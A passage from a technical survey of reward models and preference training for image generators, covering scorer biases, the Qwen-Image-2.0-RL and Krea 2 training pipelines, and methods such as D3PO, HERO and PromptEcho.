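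Suppose the generator starts out making equal numbers of paintings and photographs. With $\beta = 1$, training shifts the output to 60% paintings, which matches the share of people who prefer them. With $\beta = 0.1$, it shifts to 98.3%. A person who wants a photograph used to get one 50% of the time and now gets one in 59 tries. But the chance that a random person gets the kind of picture they prefer rises from 50% to 60%, so the change would count as an improvement in a majority vote.

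Before training, 94% of users who each receive four pictures would find at least one of the kind they prefer. Afterward, only 63% would. Averaging people's preferences does more harm when variety is lost, because a varied set gives people with minority tastes something to choose.

Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. Two ImageReward annotators agreed on only 65% of pairs. The predictor behind many aesthetic rewards learned only average votes, although Taylor and colleagues note that the competition photographs in its training data came with the full spread. Earlier researchers had found that photographs with divided votes tended to be unconventional, for example in their technique.

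Bansal and colleagues use "hidden local preference neighborhoods" to mean small visual variations around one preferred image, not groups of people with different tastes. Their November 2026 method starts from 7,459 human choices. It makes 100 altered copies of each winning image, with effects such as blur, noise, warping and color changes, and uses a selection of them as rejected images for DPO. Three annotators ranked the results. On one set of prompts, they put the version of Stable Diffusion XL trained this way first 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a version trained on the original pairs.

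The method gets more out of each judgment, but it doesn't recover dissenting preferences. It may make a shared standard stricter, because it treats every copy with added blur or noise as worse than the clean picture, though some photographers blur pictures on purpose. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a single ordering may miss differences between individuals and suggest personalized neighborhoods as future work.

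### What scorers mark down

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested what happens when somebody asks for an unattractive picture. They took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to add qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colors. They generated pictures from both versions of each caption, then gave reward models the altered caption and checked whether the models scored the picture that matched it higher. They used a large VLM's judgments as the correct answers, and these agreed well with human judgments.

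| Scorer | Chose the picture that followed the altered caption |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| BLIP | 96.5% |

CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, did best. ImageReward is based on BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2.1 are based on CLIP, so preference training apparently made these models score an attractive picture higher than a requested one.

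HPSv3's result is consistent with how its developers collected judgments. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the team then kept only pairs on which annotators almost all agreed. Guo and colleagues observe that this removes the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes.

The bias extends to emotion. The team edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, and paired them with prompts describing the new emotion. HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time. HPSv3 also rated clean generated pictures an average of 5.9 points higher than 2,928 competition photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, even though the prompts specified those effects. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas attractive AI images typically score 10 to 15.

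Some generators end up with these preferences too. After DanceGRPO training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, a version of FLUX.1-dev drew happy faces better than before and angry ones much worse. For about 64% of the altered captions, its picture matched the altered caption no better than the picture it drew from the plain caption. But a Stable Diffusion model trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO followed altered captions about as often as it had before training. The damage evidently depends on the scorer, and PickScore had done far better than HPSv2.1 in the scorer test.

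There is less direct evidence about how scorers treat particular faces and bodies. Taylor and colleagues examined the captions of 1.2 billion web images that the LAION predictor had rated at least 4.5. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The word "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions of high-scoring images, and "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20. Captions describe pictures only crudely, so these counts can't isolate the effect of a face. Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on ImageReward made skin tones less evenly distributed is more relevant, but it describes one generator's output, not how the scorer rates particular people.

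### Shared defaults and personal scores

A developer can reply that most prompts don't specify a style, and that a picture most people like is a sensible default for those prompts. The 60–40 arithmetic supports this when a user gets only one picture and the developer knows nothing about the user. Guo and colleagues accept a general preference as a default but object when it overrides what a user has explicitly asked for.

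A model can make conventionally attractive pictures by default and still make an ugly one on request, as Google's Nano Banana did. Its pictures from the plain captions scored about 12.1 on HPSv3, nearly the same as FLUX.1-dev's 12.2. With the altered captions, its score dropped by 9.4 points, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev and 1.1 for the DanceGRPO version. Nano Banana is a closed model, so other developers can't learn from these scores how to get the same result.

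Training with several rewards can restore qualities that those rewards measure. Zhang and colleagues used three rewards together to make the distribution of skin tones more even than it was before training. But a fixed weighted sum of rewards is still a single score that ranks one image highest, and DanceGRPO's videos show that the average can rise while one of the rewards falls. Adding rewards also doesn't help a minority whose taste none of them represents.

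Fitting a separate reward model to each person addresses the 60–40 split directly, but it requires a record of that person's choices. The personal rewards fitted to Pick-a-Pic's records covered only some of its most active users, and a new user has no such record. Personalization also does not prevent collapse, because a generator that maximized one person's score without any penalty would still give that person the same picture every time.

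## Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and Krea 2: reward models in production

Researchers usually test these methods by training an open model on one or two published scorers. A company that sells image generation needs one model that can handle portraits, posters, landscapes and anything else customers request, and it can pay for its own ratings. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a report on training such a model, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, and Krea, which sells image-making tools, published one on Krea 2. Both teams first fine-tuned their model on curated images, then used GRPO-style training with several rewards at once.

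### Qwen's three rewards

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba built the model that reinforcement learning started from. Pretraining took 950,000 steps, and the team began filtering the images for aesthetics when it moved to a resolution of 1,024 pixels. It then fine-tuned the model for about 10,000 steps on strictly filtered, hand-curated pictures to improve the aesthetic quality of its output. Each fine-tuning batch held 4,000 to 16,000 images, depending on resolution, so the model was trained on between 40 and 160 million images in this stage, counting repeats.

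Xu and colleagues (not the Xu on the ImageReward team) then fine-tuned vision-language models to act as three scorers. The alignment scorer first checks whether the right objects appear in the right numbers, then checks their attributes, positions and actions. An image that fails the first check gets a low score regardless of the others. Beauty does not affect this score. The aesthetic scorer rates composition, lighting, texture and overall coherence.

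The portrait scorer checks for wrong finger counts and distorted bodies, and also rates skin, hair and facial attractiveness. An extra finger is an error regardless of taste, but attractiveness is subjective, so rewarding it favors the raters' idea of good looks whenever the prompt doesn't specify the face. Xu and colleagues refer to "the standards of human beauty" as though there were only one set, and they don't report testing whether the generated faces became more alike.

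Each scorer rates an image from 1 to 5. Instead of taking the most probable rating, the team averages all five, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ that the scorer gives to each rating $s$:

$$R(x,c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.80 + 1.00, or 3.65. A second image with probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 scores 4.09. The most probable rating is 4 for both, so using only that rating would produce a tie, from which GRPO learns nothing. The average hides uncertainty, though. An image that is certain to get a 3 scores the same as one with a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5.

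### Combining the rewards and choosing the prompts

For each group of images, the program normalizes every reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_k(x_i, c) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's average and standard deviation on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. The table shows four images generated from one prompt and scored by two equally weighted rewards.

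| Image | Alignment | Aesthetics | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3.7 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 3.7 | 0 |

If the program added the raw scores before normalizing them, alignment would decide almost everything, because its scores vary ten times as much. Normalizing each reward separately prevents that, but it gives small differences in attractiveness much more influence. Images A and D come out equal, although D is only 0.2 points more attractive and misses something the user asked for. Xu and colleagues describe their rewards as layers, with faithfulness to the prompt as the foundation. The weighted sum doesn't enforce that order, so it depends on the weights. The team sets these by prompt category, giving the portrait reward more weight for portrait prompts and alignment more weight for typography prompts.

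Before training, the team also discards prompts from which the model would learn little. The base model generates a group of images for each candidate prompt, and the team keeps the prompt only if the gap between the best and worst combined scores exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the team would drop a prompt whose images score between 3.6 and 3.7 and keep one whose images score between 2.1 and 4.2. This saves computation and removes the groups in which normalization would most magnify scorer error.

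The filter has two weaknesses. A wide gap can also mean that the scorer is erratic on that prompt, and a prompt that the base model always fails looks as uninformative as one it always gets right. DDPO's prompt for a dolphin on a bike might not have passed the filter, although that experiment suggests that a model can learn to handle such prompts by training on easier ones.

Qwen-Image-2.0 makes its training images in 40 steps. When the team trained on all 40, reward hacking began within a few iterations, so it now trains on a subset, mostly the noisy early steps that determine the layout. This is a reasonable defense against false texture, which appears late in sampling. But Barceló and colleagues found that most of the change DDPO made to their face generator came from the noisiest steps, and they protected variety by leaving those steps mostly alone. Alibaba's team concentrates training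 on the noisy steps and reports no measure of variety, so its remedy for reward hacking may have worsened the loss of variety.

### Two teachers and one student

Qwen-Image-2.0 both generates and edits images, and training a model for one task can make it worse at the other, so Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each. The editing model had its own rewards, one for following the instruction and one for keeping a person's face recognizable. A specialized face-comparison network provided the second reward, because the vision-language model missed subtle changes in identity.

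On-policy distillation then combined the two in a single student, which started from the base model. The student makes an image in its usual way, and the program saves every noisy image along the path. At each of these, it asks the teacher for that task which velocity it would have predicted, and trains the student to match:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n} \big\| v_{\text{student}}(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) \big\|^2\Big]$$

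"On-policy" means that the student trains on its own paths. If it trained only on the teachers' paths, it would never be trained to recover from its own small errors, which can lead to noisy images that no teacher would have produced.

The team justifies the loss with a known bound on the distance $W_2$ between the student's and the teacher's distributions of finished images:

$$W_2 \;\le\; \left(\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\| v_{\text{student}} - v_{\text{teacher}} \|^2\, dt\right)^{1/2} \exp\left(\int_0^1 L_t\, dt\right)$$

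$L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between similar noisy images. Only the first factor depends on the student, so reducing the loss lowers the bound. If $L_t$ averages 3, the second factor is $e^3$, or about 20, so the finished images could differ much more than the velocities do.

Because this stage uses neither reward models nor target images, it should introduce no new reward hacking, although the student can copy exploits its teachers learned. Xu and colleagues compared the distilled student with a single model trained on both tasks and all the rewards together. The single model improved on the base model, but the student's images were sharper, followed prompts better and kept faces more recognizable. The evidence is a set of sample images, and the student benefited from three training runs instead of one.

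### Qwen's gains

The team evaluated the finished model on Qwen-Image-Bench, whose judge is a model trained on more than 130,000 images labeled by 80 professional artists.

| Category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
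| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

The aesthetics score rose least, even though aesthetics had its own reward. Curated fine-tuning may already have made most of the easy improvements, or the artists' taste may differ from the taste of the people who rated images for the reward. The overall gain moved the model past ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 (57.22) but left it well behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2 (64.69).

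Votes from people are stronger evidence. In a text-to-image arena, where users choose between images from two unnamed models, the rating rose from 1115 to 1193. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 78 points corresponds to winning

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-78/400}} = 0.61$$

or 61% of comparisons with the base model. Ratings rose in all eight subcategories, most of all in 3D modeling (93 points) and photorealism (91). Editing gained 93 points in its own arena, which corresponds to 63%. Ban and colleagues' recipe had gained a similar 69 points for FLUX.2-dev.

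The 61% shows that a model already fine-tuned on a large curated set still had room to improve. But it measures the whole pipeline, including the distillation, so we can't tell from it what the aesthetic reward contributed.

### Krea's case against filtering for beauty

Krea 2 has 12 billion parameters, and Krea (2026) released its weights on June 22. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues complain that image generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks. They want a model that people can use to explore styles, which affects how they choose pretraining images.

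Developers, including Alibaba, commonly discard images that an aesthetic predictor scores low. Lee and colleagues object that such predictors have built-in biases. A predictor may give a low score to a photograph with intentional motion blur or softness. They also argue that an ugly image can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like can later be steered away from it.

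In Guo and colleagues' tests, HPSv3 rated photographs with deliberate effects well below clean generated pictures, which supports the first argument. The second argument is plausible, but Krea published no experiment that tests it.

Krea's rule is less strict than the objection suggests. At higher resolutions the team does use aesthetic scores, but only to remove extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring images more often. It removes all AI-generated images because it found that even a small proportion biased the output. The model still trains on its own images later, during reinforcement learning, but it learns from how they compare rather than learning to copy them all.

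The team then fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images. Krea therefore selects for beauty only after the model has learned what blur and bad light look like. Lee and colleagues found that once a curated set is large enough, its quality matters far more than its size. They tuned separate versions for different kinds of image and averaged the weights. This stage also reduced the oversaturated colors and poor textures of earlier versions, correcting a fault that training on HPSv2 tends to cause.

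### From preference pairs to four rewards

Krea next trained the model on pairs of images with a variant of DPO. Most of the pairs in the first round came from an automated pipeline and included at least one of the model's own images. The second round used only judgments from Krea's staff, who knew the model's strengths and quirks.

Lee and colleagues encountered a flaw in DPO. Its loss depends only on how much the preferred image's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so training can reduce the loss while making both images less probable. Suppose the preferred image becomes 7 times less probable than under the original model and the rejected one 148 times less. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the generator now produces the preferred image far less often. In Krea's runs, this drift eventually showed up as fine-grained artifacts. The team's variant,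 STPO, adds a second loss to limit the drift, though the report doesn't include its formula.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with four rewards, of which the aesthetic reward has the most influence. Lee and colleagues regard prompt following and text rendering as more concrete because a program can check them against the request. A judge model does this by breaking each prompt into requirements and checking the image against each one.

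The fourth reward penalizes artifacts. With rewards only for aesthetics and prompt following, the generator learned to make pictures that looked fine at a glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or garbled text. General-purpose vision-language models often missed these faults, so Krea trained a dedicated detector. Hong and colleagues had found the same weakness in the rewards used to train Janus-Pro, a much weaker generator. Their remedy took less work, since they only reworded the question they gave an existing model, but Krea reports no accuracy figure that would allow a comparison.

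Krea also selects prompts by how much the rewards vary within a group. Alibaba's team describes filtering its prompts once, using the base model. Krea keeps checking during training and gives less weight to prompts that have become too easy, stay too hard or produce similar scores. Repeated checks are useful because a prompt whose scores vary at the start may no longer help with training once the model has improved.

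Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks among the top ten models on Artificial Analysis's text-to-image leaderboard, and second among models from independent labs. They don't report scores from before and after reinforcement learning, so how much each training stage contributed is unknown.

### The diversity reward that had to stay

Users type short prompts, but image generators train on long captions, so Krea puts a language model, called the prompt expander, between the user and the generator. To train it, the team had another language model shorten detailed captions into prompts like those a user might type, and trained the expander to turn these back into the detailed captions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the expander for the quality of the resulting pictures and for keeping to the original request. Safety checks gated the whole reward.

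The expander could also collapse into a single style, for example by turning every request for a fox into the same golden-hour photograph. Users would then get only that style, even if the generator could draw many others. Lee and colleagues added a reward for differences between the pictures in a group. They measured these differences with DINOv3, a network that converts images into lists of numbers that can be compared.

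They also tried reducing the weight of this reward during training, but the images quickly became alike once the weight was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout. This fits Jena and colleagues' proof that maximizing a score favors whichever image scores highest. Variety learned earlier in training doesn't last once the objective stops rewarding it.

The reward applies to the expander, and none of the generator's four rewards measures variety. Alibaba's prompt enhancer has a similar design, but the rewards Zhao and colleagues list for it cover visual consistency, aesthetics and rules about the text, not variety.

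### Ratings or choices?

The two companies trained their aesthetic scorers on different kinds of judgment. Xu and colleagues compared both kinds by fine-tuning the same vision-language model twice, once on 1-to-5 ratings of single images and once with the Bradley–Terry loss on choices between two images. They then trained a generator with each scorer. The scorer trained on ratings led to finer texture and fewer artifacts, and Alibaba adopted ratings for all its scorers of this kind.

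The comparison isn't clean because the instructions and prompts differed, although the images came from the same pool of generators. People who rated single images scored technical quality and fidelity, and looked specifically for AI faults such as unnatural smoothing and repeated texture. People who compared pairs had to consider the match to the prompt first, then distortions, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last. The team argues that good generators usually pass the first two tests, so the choice depends on texture and aesthetic appeal. Even so, the ratings may have produced better results because their instructions described the desired images better. The published evidence consists of images for three prompts, with no vote count.

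Xu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a rating records how good an image is, while a choice records only which image is better. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so adding two points to every image of a prompt would leave the update unchanged. Ratings could still help while the scorer is being trained, because they allow comparisons between images of different prompts. The scorer can't learn from choices between images of the same prompt that one prompt's best image is worse than another prompt's worst.

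Krea fitted its scorer to pairwise choices, but Lee and colleagues describe no test of ratings, so this does little to contradict Alibaba's finding. They compared two ways of using the same choices: a Bradley–Terry scorer that scores one image at a time, and a vision-language model that picks the better of two. The vision-language model can reason about the pair, but its answer may depend on the order of the images, and comparing every pair in a group takes much more computation, as it did in Pref-GRPO. Krea chose the Bradley–Terry scorer as the best compromise between quality and computation.

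A fair test would have the same people rate and compare the same images under the same instructions. The ImageReward annotators came close to this in 2023. They both rated and ranked the images for each prompt, but the team trained its scorer only on the rankings.

### Guidance on or off?

Developers can use classifier-free guidance when the generator makes its training images, when they compute the update, at both points or at neither.

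Xu and colleagues tried three of these options. Using guidance both to generate the images and in the update made training unstable and the images incoherent. Without guidance, the reward rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its ability to reproduce styles and the likenesses of celebrities. The team thinks the base model relies on guidance to make full use of what it has learned. They chose to use guidance when generating the images but not in the update.

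Krea also tested the options and left guidance out of the whole stage. Lee and colleagues wanted the training images to come from the same distribution that the update changes, and to avoid computing the extra prediction guidance requires. Unguided images soon came close to guided ones in quality. Users can still turn guidance on afterward to improve the images further.

In Luo's experiments, DiffusionNFT reached a higher PickScore with guidance off during training, which favors Krea's choice. Alibaba's loss is presumably of the same general type as DiffusionNFT's, because its training images come from a noiseless sampler, which provides no step probabilities. But PickScore wouldn't show whether a model had lost the ability to draw a celebrity's face, which is the damage Xu and colleagues reported. The better choice may also depend on how heavily the base model relies on guidance.

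Neither company published figures for its comparison. Outsiders could run their own comparison on Krea's model, since the *Krea 2* code repository (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) offers a base version for research on post-training.

Alibaba and Krea trained their models differently, but the finished models are similar in that both have much of the benefit of guidance built into their weights. During Alibaba's distillation, the student learns without guidance to match teachers that use it, so it can produce guided results from a single prediction. Krea's training also improved its model's results from a single prediction. A model that can do without guidance needs half as many predictions per image.

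Krea may soon adopt distillation from several teachers too. Lee and colleagues have tried it on internal models and think it would let different teams improve different abilities without undoing each other's work. Krea has since released Krea 3, a model for editing images.

### Three other systems

Alibaba also makes Z-Image, a smaller generator with 6 billion parameters. *Z-Image* (2025) describes curated fine-tuning as deliberately narrowing the model's output toward consistent, high-quality images. Dai and colleagues suspected something similar about Emu. The Z-Image team showed the model rare subjects more often to keep them from disappearing.

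It then divided the remaining work by type of criterion. DPO handled criteria with a right answer, such as counting and spelling, because a vision-language model could produce the pairs and people only had to check them. GRPO handled realism, beauty, and instruction following. For the instruction-following score, raters clicked on each part of the prompt that the image had missed, so an image that satisfied 9 of 12 parts would score 0.75. All post-training took 24,000 of the project's 314,000 GPU-hours and cost about $48,000.

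The fast, eight-step version of Z-Image combined reinforcement learning with distillation. One loss raised the reward while another kept the student's images close to the teacher's distribution. The second loss served the same purpose as a KL penalty in other methods, and the team credits it with preventing reward hacking.

Tencent selected for beauty at nearly every stage of developing HunyuanImage 3.0. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting more than 10 billion images to nearly 5 billion, partly with an aesthetic scorer based on criteria that the company's artists wrote for color, light and composition. Fine-tuning used progressively better-curated images. DPO then reduced distortions, and MixGRPO, which adds sampling noise at only some steps, was used to improve aesthetics and the match to the prompt and to reduce artifacts. Finally, SRPO, a gradient-based method,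 targeted faults such as oversaturation and poor skin texture.

Tencent's last method, ReDA, again uses curated images in the reward. It trains the generator to reduce the difference between its output and a "high-reward distribution", which the team defines with a varied set of high-quality images.

The Chinese company StepFun came closest to training without curated images. The first NextStep model had 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 300 steps of DPO. *NextStep-1.1* (2026) replaced both with 1,000 steps of GRPO, using PickScore and a reward for correct text. But pretraining still ended with 20,000 steps on high-quality curated data.

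StepFun's experience also shows that a method may not transfer easily between generators. When the team applied Flow-GRPO to NextStep, which builds an image piece by piece, training sometimes collapsed and PickScore fell. The team attributed this to training on images generated with slightly outdated weights and to small numerical mismatches. To fix it, they trained only on images from the current model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where Flow-GRPO already worked, the revised method achieved a slightly higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO (23.66 against 23.31).

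### Replacing curated images or adding to them

| System | Curated images before reinforcement learning | Preference pairs used for DPO | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | about 10,000 steps, partly hand-selected | none reported | prompt match, aesthetics, portraits |
| Krea 2 | small hand-picked sets | automated, then in-house judgments | aesthetics, prompt match, text, artifacts |
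| Z-Image | highly curated set, balanced by subject | counting and text | realism, aesthetics, instruction following |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | several rounds of rising quality | distortions | aesthetics, artifacts, prompt match |
| NextStep-1.1 | 20,000 steps at the end of pretraining | none | PickScore, text |

All five developers trained on curated images before using a reward model, including the two most critical of common practice in choosing data or scaling up models. In production, then, reward models have supplemented curated images rather than replaced them. This order makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator already produces. Fine-tuning on curated images makes good pictures common enough for the reward model to detect differences worth learning from. Training with the reward then targets mistakes that no collection of good pictures contains.

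None of these companies reports what would happen if it skipped the curated images and trained longer on the reward. The nearest evidence is Ye and colleagues' video experiment, where reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model reached about the same reward as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. However, their method still used target images in its loss.

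## Teaching a new criterion without a large preference dataset

Alibaba and Krea could pay people to rate images for the qualities they wanted. Someone with less money has to rely on a published reward model, which may not measure the right thing. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". The model succeeded 41% of the time before tuning and 37.5% after 50 rounds of DDPO with PickScore as the reward. The drop is small enough to be chance, but PickScore was evidently no help with this request, despite being trained on more than half a million human choices. The researchers suspect that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in front of it.

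### D3PO: training directly on people's choices

One way to teach a new criterion is to have people judge the generator's images while it trains. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) does this with a method called D3PO. D3PO makes several images from the same starting noise, has a person pick the better ones, and then applies the DPO loss directly to the generator.

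Applying that loss to a whole denoising path would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory, because the program would have to store gradients for 20 to 50 noisy images at once. D3PO therefore applies it to one step at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t, c)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t, c)}\right)$$

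Here $w$ marks the path to the preferred image and $l$ marks the path to the rejected one. The loss treats every step on the preferred path as better than the matching step on the rejected path, much as DDPO gives all steps the same credit.

D3PO's derivation leaves out the factor that makes the ideal solution's probabilities sum to one. PRDP could cancel its own factor because both images came from the same prompt. In D3PO, the factor cancels only at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise. After that, the two noisy images differ, so the loss is an approximation.

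The first tests of D3PO used a program instead of people to choose between images, based on file size or the LAION aesthetic score. D3PO improved these measures nearly as much as methods that used the scores themselves, although it received only the program's choices.

People then judged three qualities that the team had no reliable scorer for:

- **Normal hands.** Someone sorted 1,000 images into normal and deformed in each of five rounds, for 5,000 judgments.
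- **Safety.** One person labeled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds and another checked the labels. Afterward, the model consistently produced safe images from prompts such as "provocative art".
- **Match to the prompt.** Sixteen people compared 4,000 pairs in each of ten rounds, for 40,000 choices. When five other raters compared four models on 300 prompts, they favored D3PO's images 55.7% of the time and the original model's 14.7%. A model fine-tuned on only the preferred images got 11%.

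The last task took more choices than the 25,205 collected for the first Human Preference Score. D3PO avoids fitting a reward model but saves little of the work of collecting judgments. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that training without a reward model leaves no reward-model errors to exploit, but that a reward model can score new prompts and be reused in later rounds of training.

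None of the three tasks was about beauty. Yang and colleagues write that reliable judges of aesthetic appeal were also lacking, but in their aesthetic experiment they used the LAION predictor in place of people.

### HERO: a few hundred judgments per prompt

Hiranaka and colleagues wanted to cut the number of judgments far enough that one person could supply them. In each round, their method, HERO, generates 64 or 128 images. The person marks the good ones and picks the best of those. A small network $E$ then learns to turn each compressed image into a list of numbers, so that good images end up closer to the best one than bad images do. With $s$ for the cosine similarity between two lists, the loss for one good and one bad image is

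$$\max\big(0,\; s(\text{best}, \text{bad}) - s(\text{best}, \text{good}) + 0.5\big)$$

The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would be correct if they were distances. If the good image's similarity to the best image is 0.6 and the bad image's is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the gap between the two similarities is 0.5.

DDPO trains the generator using each image's similarity to the best image as its reward. In the next round, new images start from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, and half of them start near the noise that produced the best one.

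The similarity score provides more information per judgment than the labels alone, which can't distinguish a nearly perfect image from a barely acceptable one. On one prompt, training with the similarity score gave a 91% success rate, compared with 78% for a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones. $E$ is effectively a very small reward model, useful for only one prompt, because it turns an image into a score learned from human judgments, although Hiranaka and colleagues say that HERO bypasses reward-model training.

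The table gives success rates in percent. For the column before PickScore, the team fine-tuned the generator with DreamBooth, a supervised method, on four images that the evaluators had picked.

| Prompt | Judgments for HERO | Untuned | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | Four picked images | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand | 1,152 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 28 | – | 34.2 |
| One blue rose in a vase | 512 | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
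| Black cat inside a box | 512 | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 512 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains from a train | 512 | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

D3PO had produced normal hands 33.3% of the time after about 5,000 judgments, and HERO needed less than a quarter as many to reach a similar rate. The comparison is loose because different people judged which hands were normal. About two thirds of the hands were still wrong with either method.

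The simpler alternatives to HERO did surprisingly well on two tasks. Rewriting the prompt was almost enough for the train-window task. Four selected images were nearly enough for the narcissus task, and one DreamBooth setting reported in an appendix reached 94% on it, slightly above HERO. HERO's advantage is clearest on the rose and cat tasks, where neither a better prompt nor a handful of examples helped much.

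In the four 512-judgment tasks, the person who trained each model also graded it, which suits a personal criterion but leaves room for bias. The graded images started from noise near the saved favorites, so the success rates apply to the generator combined with that collection of starting points. The images were slightly less varied than the untuned model's.

One experiment did involve taste: two people trained separate models on the mountain prompt, one preferring green scenery and the other snow. The team then prompted both models for a hiker on a hilltop, and each produced the kind of scenery its trainer liked. The evidence is a set of sample images, but it suggests that a preference learned from a single prompt can carry over to a related one.

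### PromptEcho: how probable is the prompt, given the picture?

A vision-language model can take over the judging entirely. DDPO's developers had LLaVA describe each picture and compared the description with the prompt. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, skip the written description. (This is an Alibaba team, unrelated to Flow-GRPO's.) They show a frozen VLM the picture with the request "Describe this image in detail" and calculate how probable the original prompt would be as its answer:

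$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p\big(c_t \mid c_{<t},\, x,\, q\big)$$

The prompt $c$ has $|c|$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each term is the log-probability of one token given the earlier ones, the picture $x$ and the request $q$. If the prompt mentions a red cup, the VLM might give "red" a probability of 0.6 when the cup in the picture is red and 0.03 when it is blue. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the wrong color would then lower the reward by $\ln 20 / 300$, or about 0.01.

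Much of a token's probability comes from grammar and has nothing to do with the picture. Since all the images in a group share the same prompt, subtracting the group's average removes most of grammar's effect.

Liu and colleagues needed no human ratings and trained no reward model, but they did start from about 100,000 high-quality images. The same VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote long captions for these images. After that, they needed only the captions, which they used as prompts.

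They used AWM to train Z-Image and a version of Qwen-Image. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared pictures made from 2,000 new captions before and after training. It chose the trained Z-Image's picture 61.5% of the time and the original's 34.7%, and the rest were ties. For Qwen-Image the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%. Those captions came from the same source as the training prompts, but scores also rose on GenEval, a separate benchmark, from 0.75 to 0.82 for Z-Image and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Qwen-Image. Z-Image also improved, but by less, when the VLM used as the scorer was a quarter of the size.

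When Liu and colleagues instead asked the same VLM to write down a score, Z-Image ended up slightly worse than before in Gemini's comparisons. The VLM often gave every picture in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO-style training nothing to learn from. But they tested only the crudest way of asking, and did not compare PromptEcho with ArtifactReward or the Qwen team's averaged ratings, which both get fine-grained scores from a direct question.

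PromptEcho measures how well an image matches its prompt, not how attractive it is. Gemini was instructed to ignore aesthetics, so the main result isn't evidence about beauty either. Two pictures that fit a caption equally well should earn about the same reward, even if one is dull. Taste can affect the reward only through the wording of captions, such as a mention of soft evening light, or through the choice of images to caption.

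Changing the request and the target text can adapt the method to other criteria. For shopping posters, the team asked the VLM to transcribe the text in the image, and the share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%. To teach composition, someone could try using a favorable verdict on a picture's composition as the target text. But Liu and colleagues warn that the VLM may know too little about fine-grained photographic aesthetics to give a useful reward.

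### Watercolors written in code

Surya Narreddi, a designer in Brooklyn, and Cameron Franz tried to teach a model what makes a good watercolor of a hibiscus, which is a matter of taste. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a small design project, not a controlled experiment. The generator is a language model, Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, which writes a program that paints the picture. Narreddi wanted people to be able to edit the pictures, which they can do more precisely by changing a line of code than by changing a prompt.

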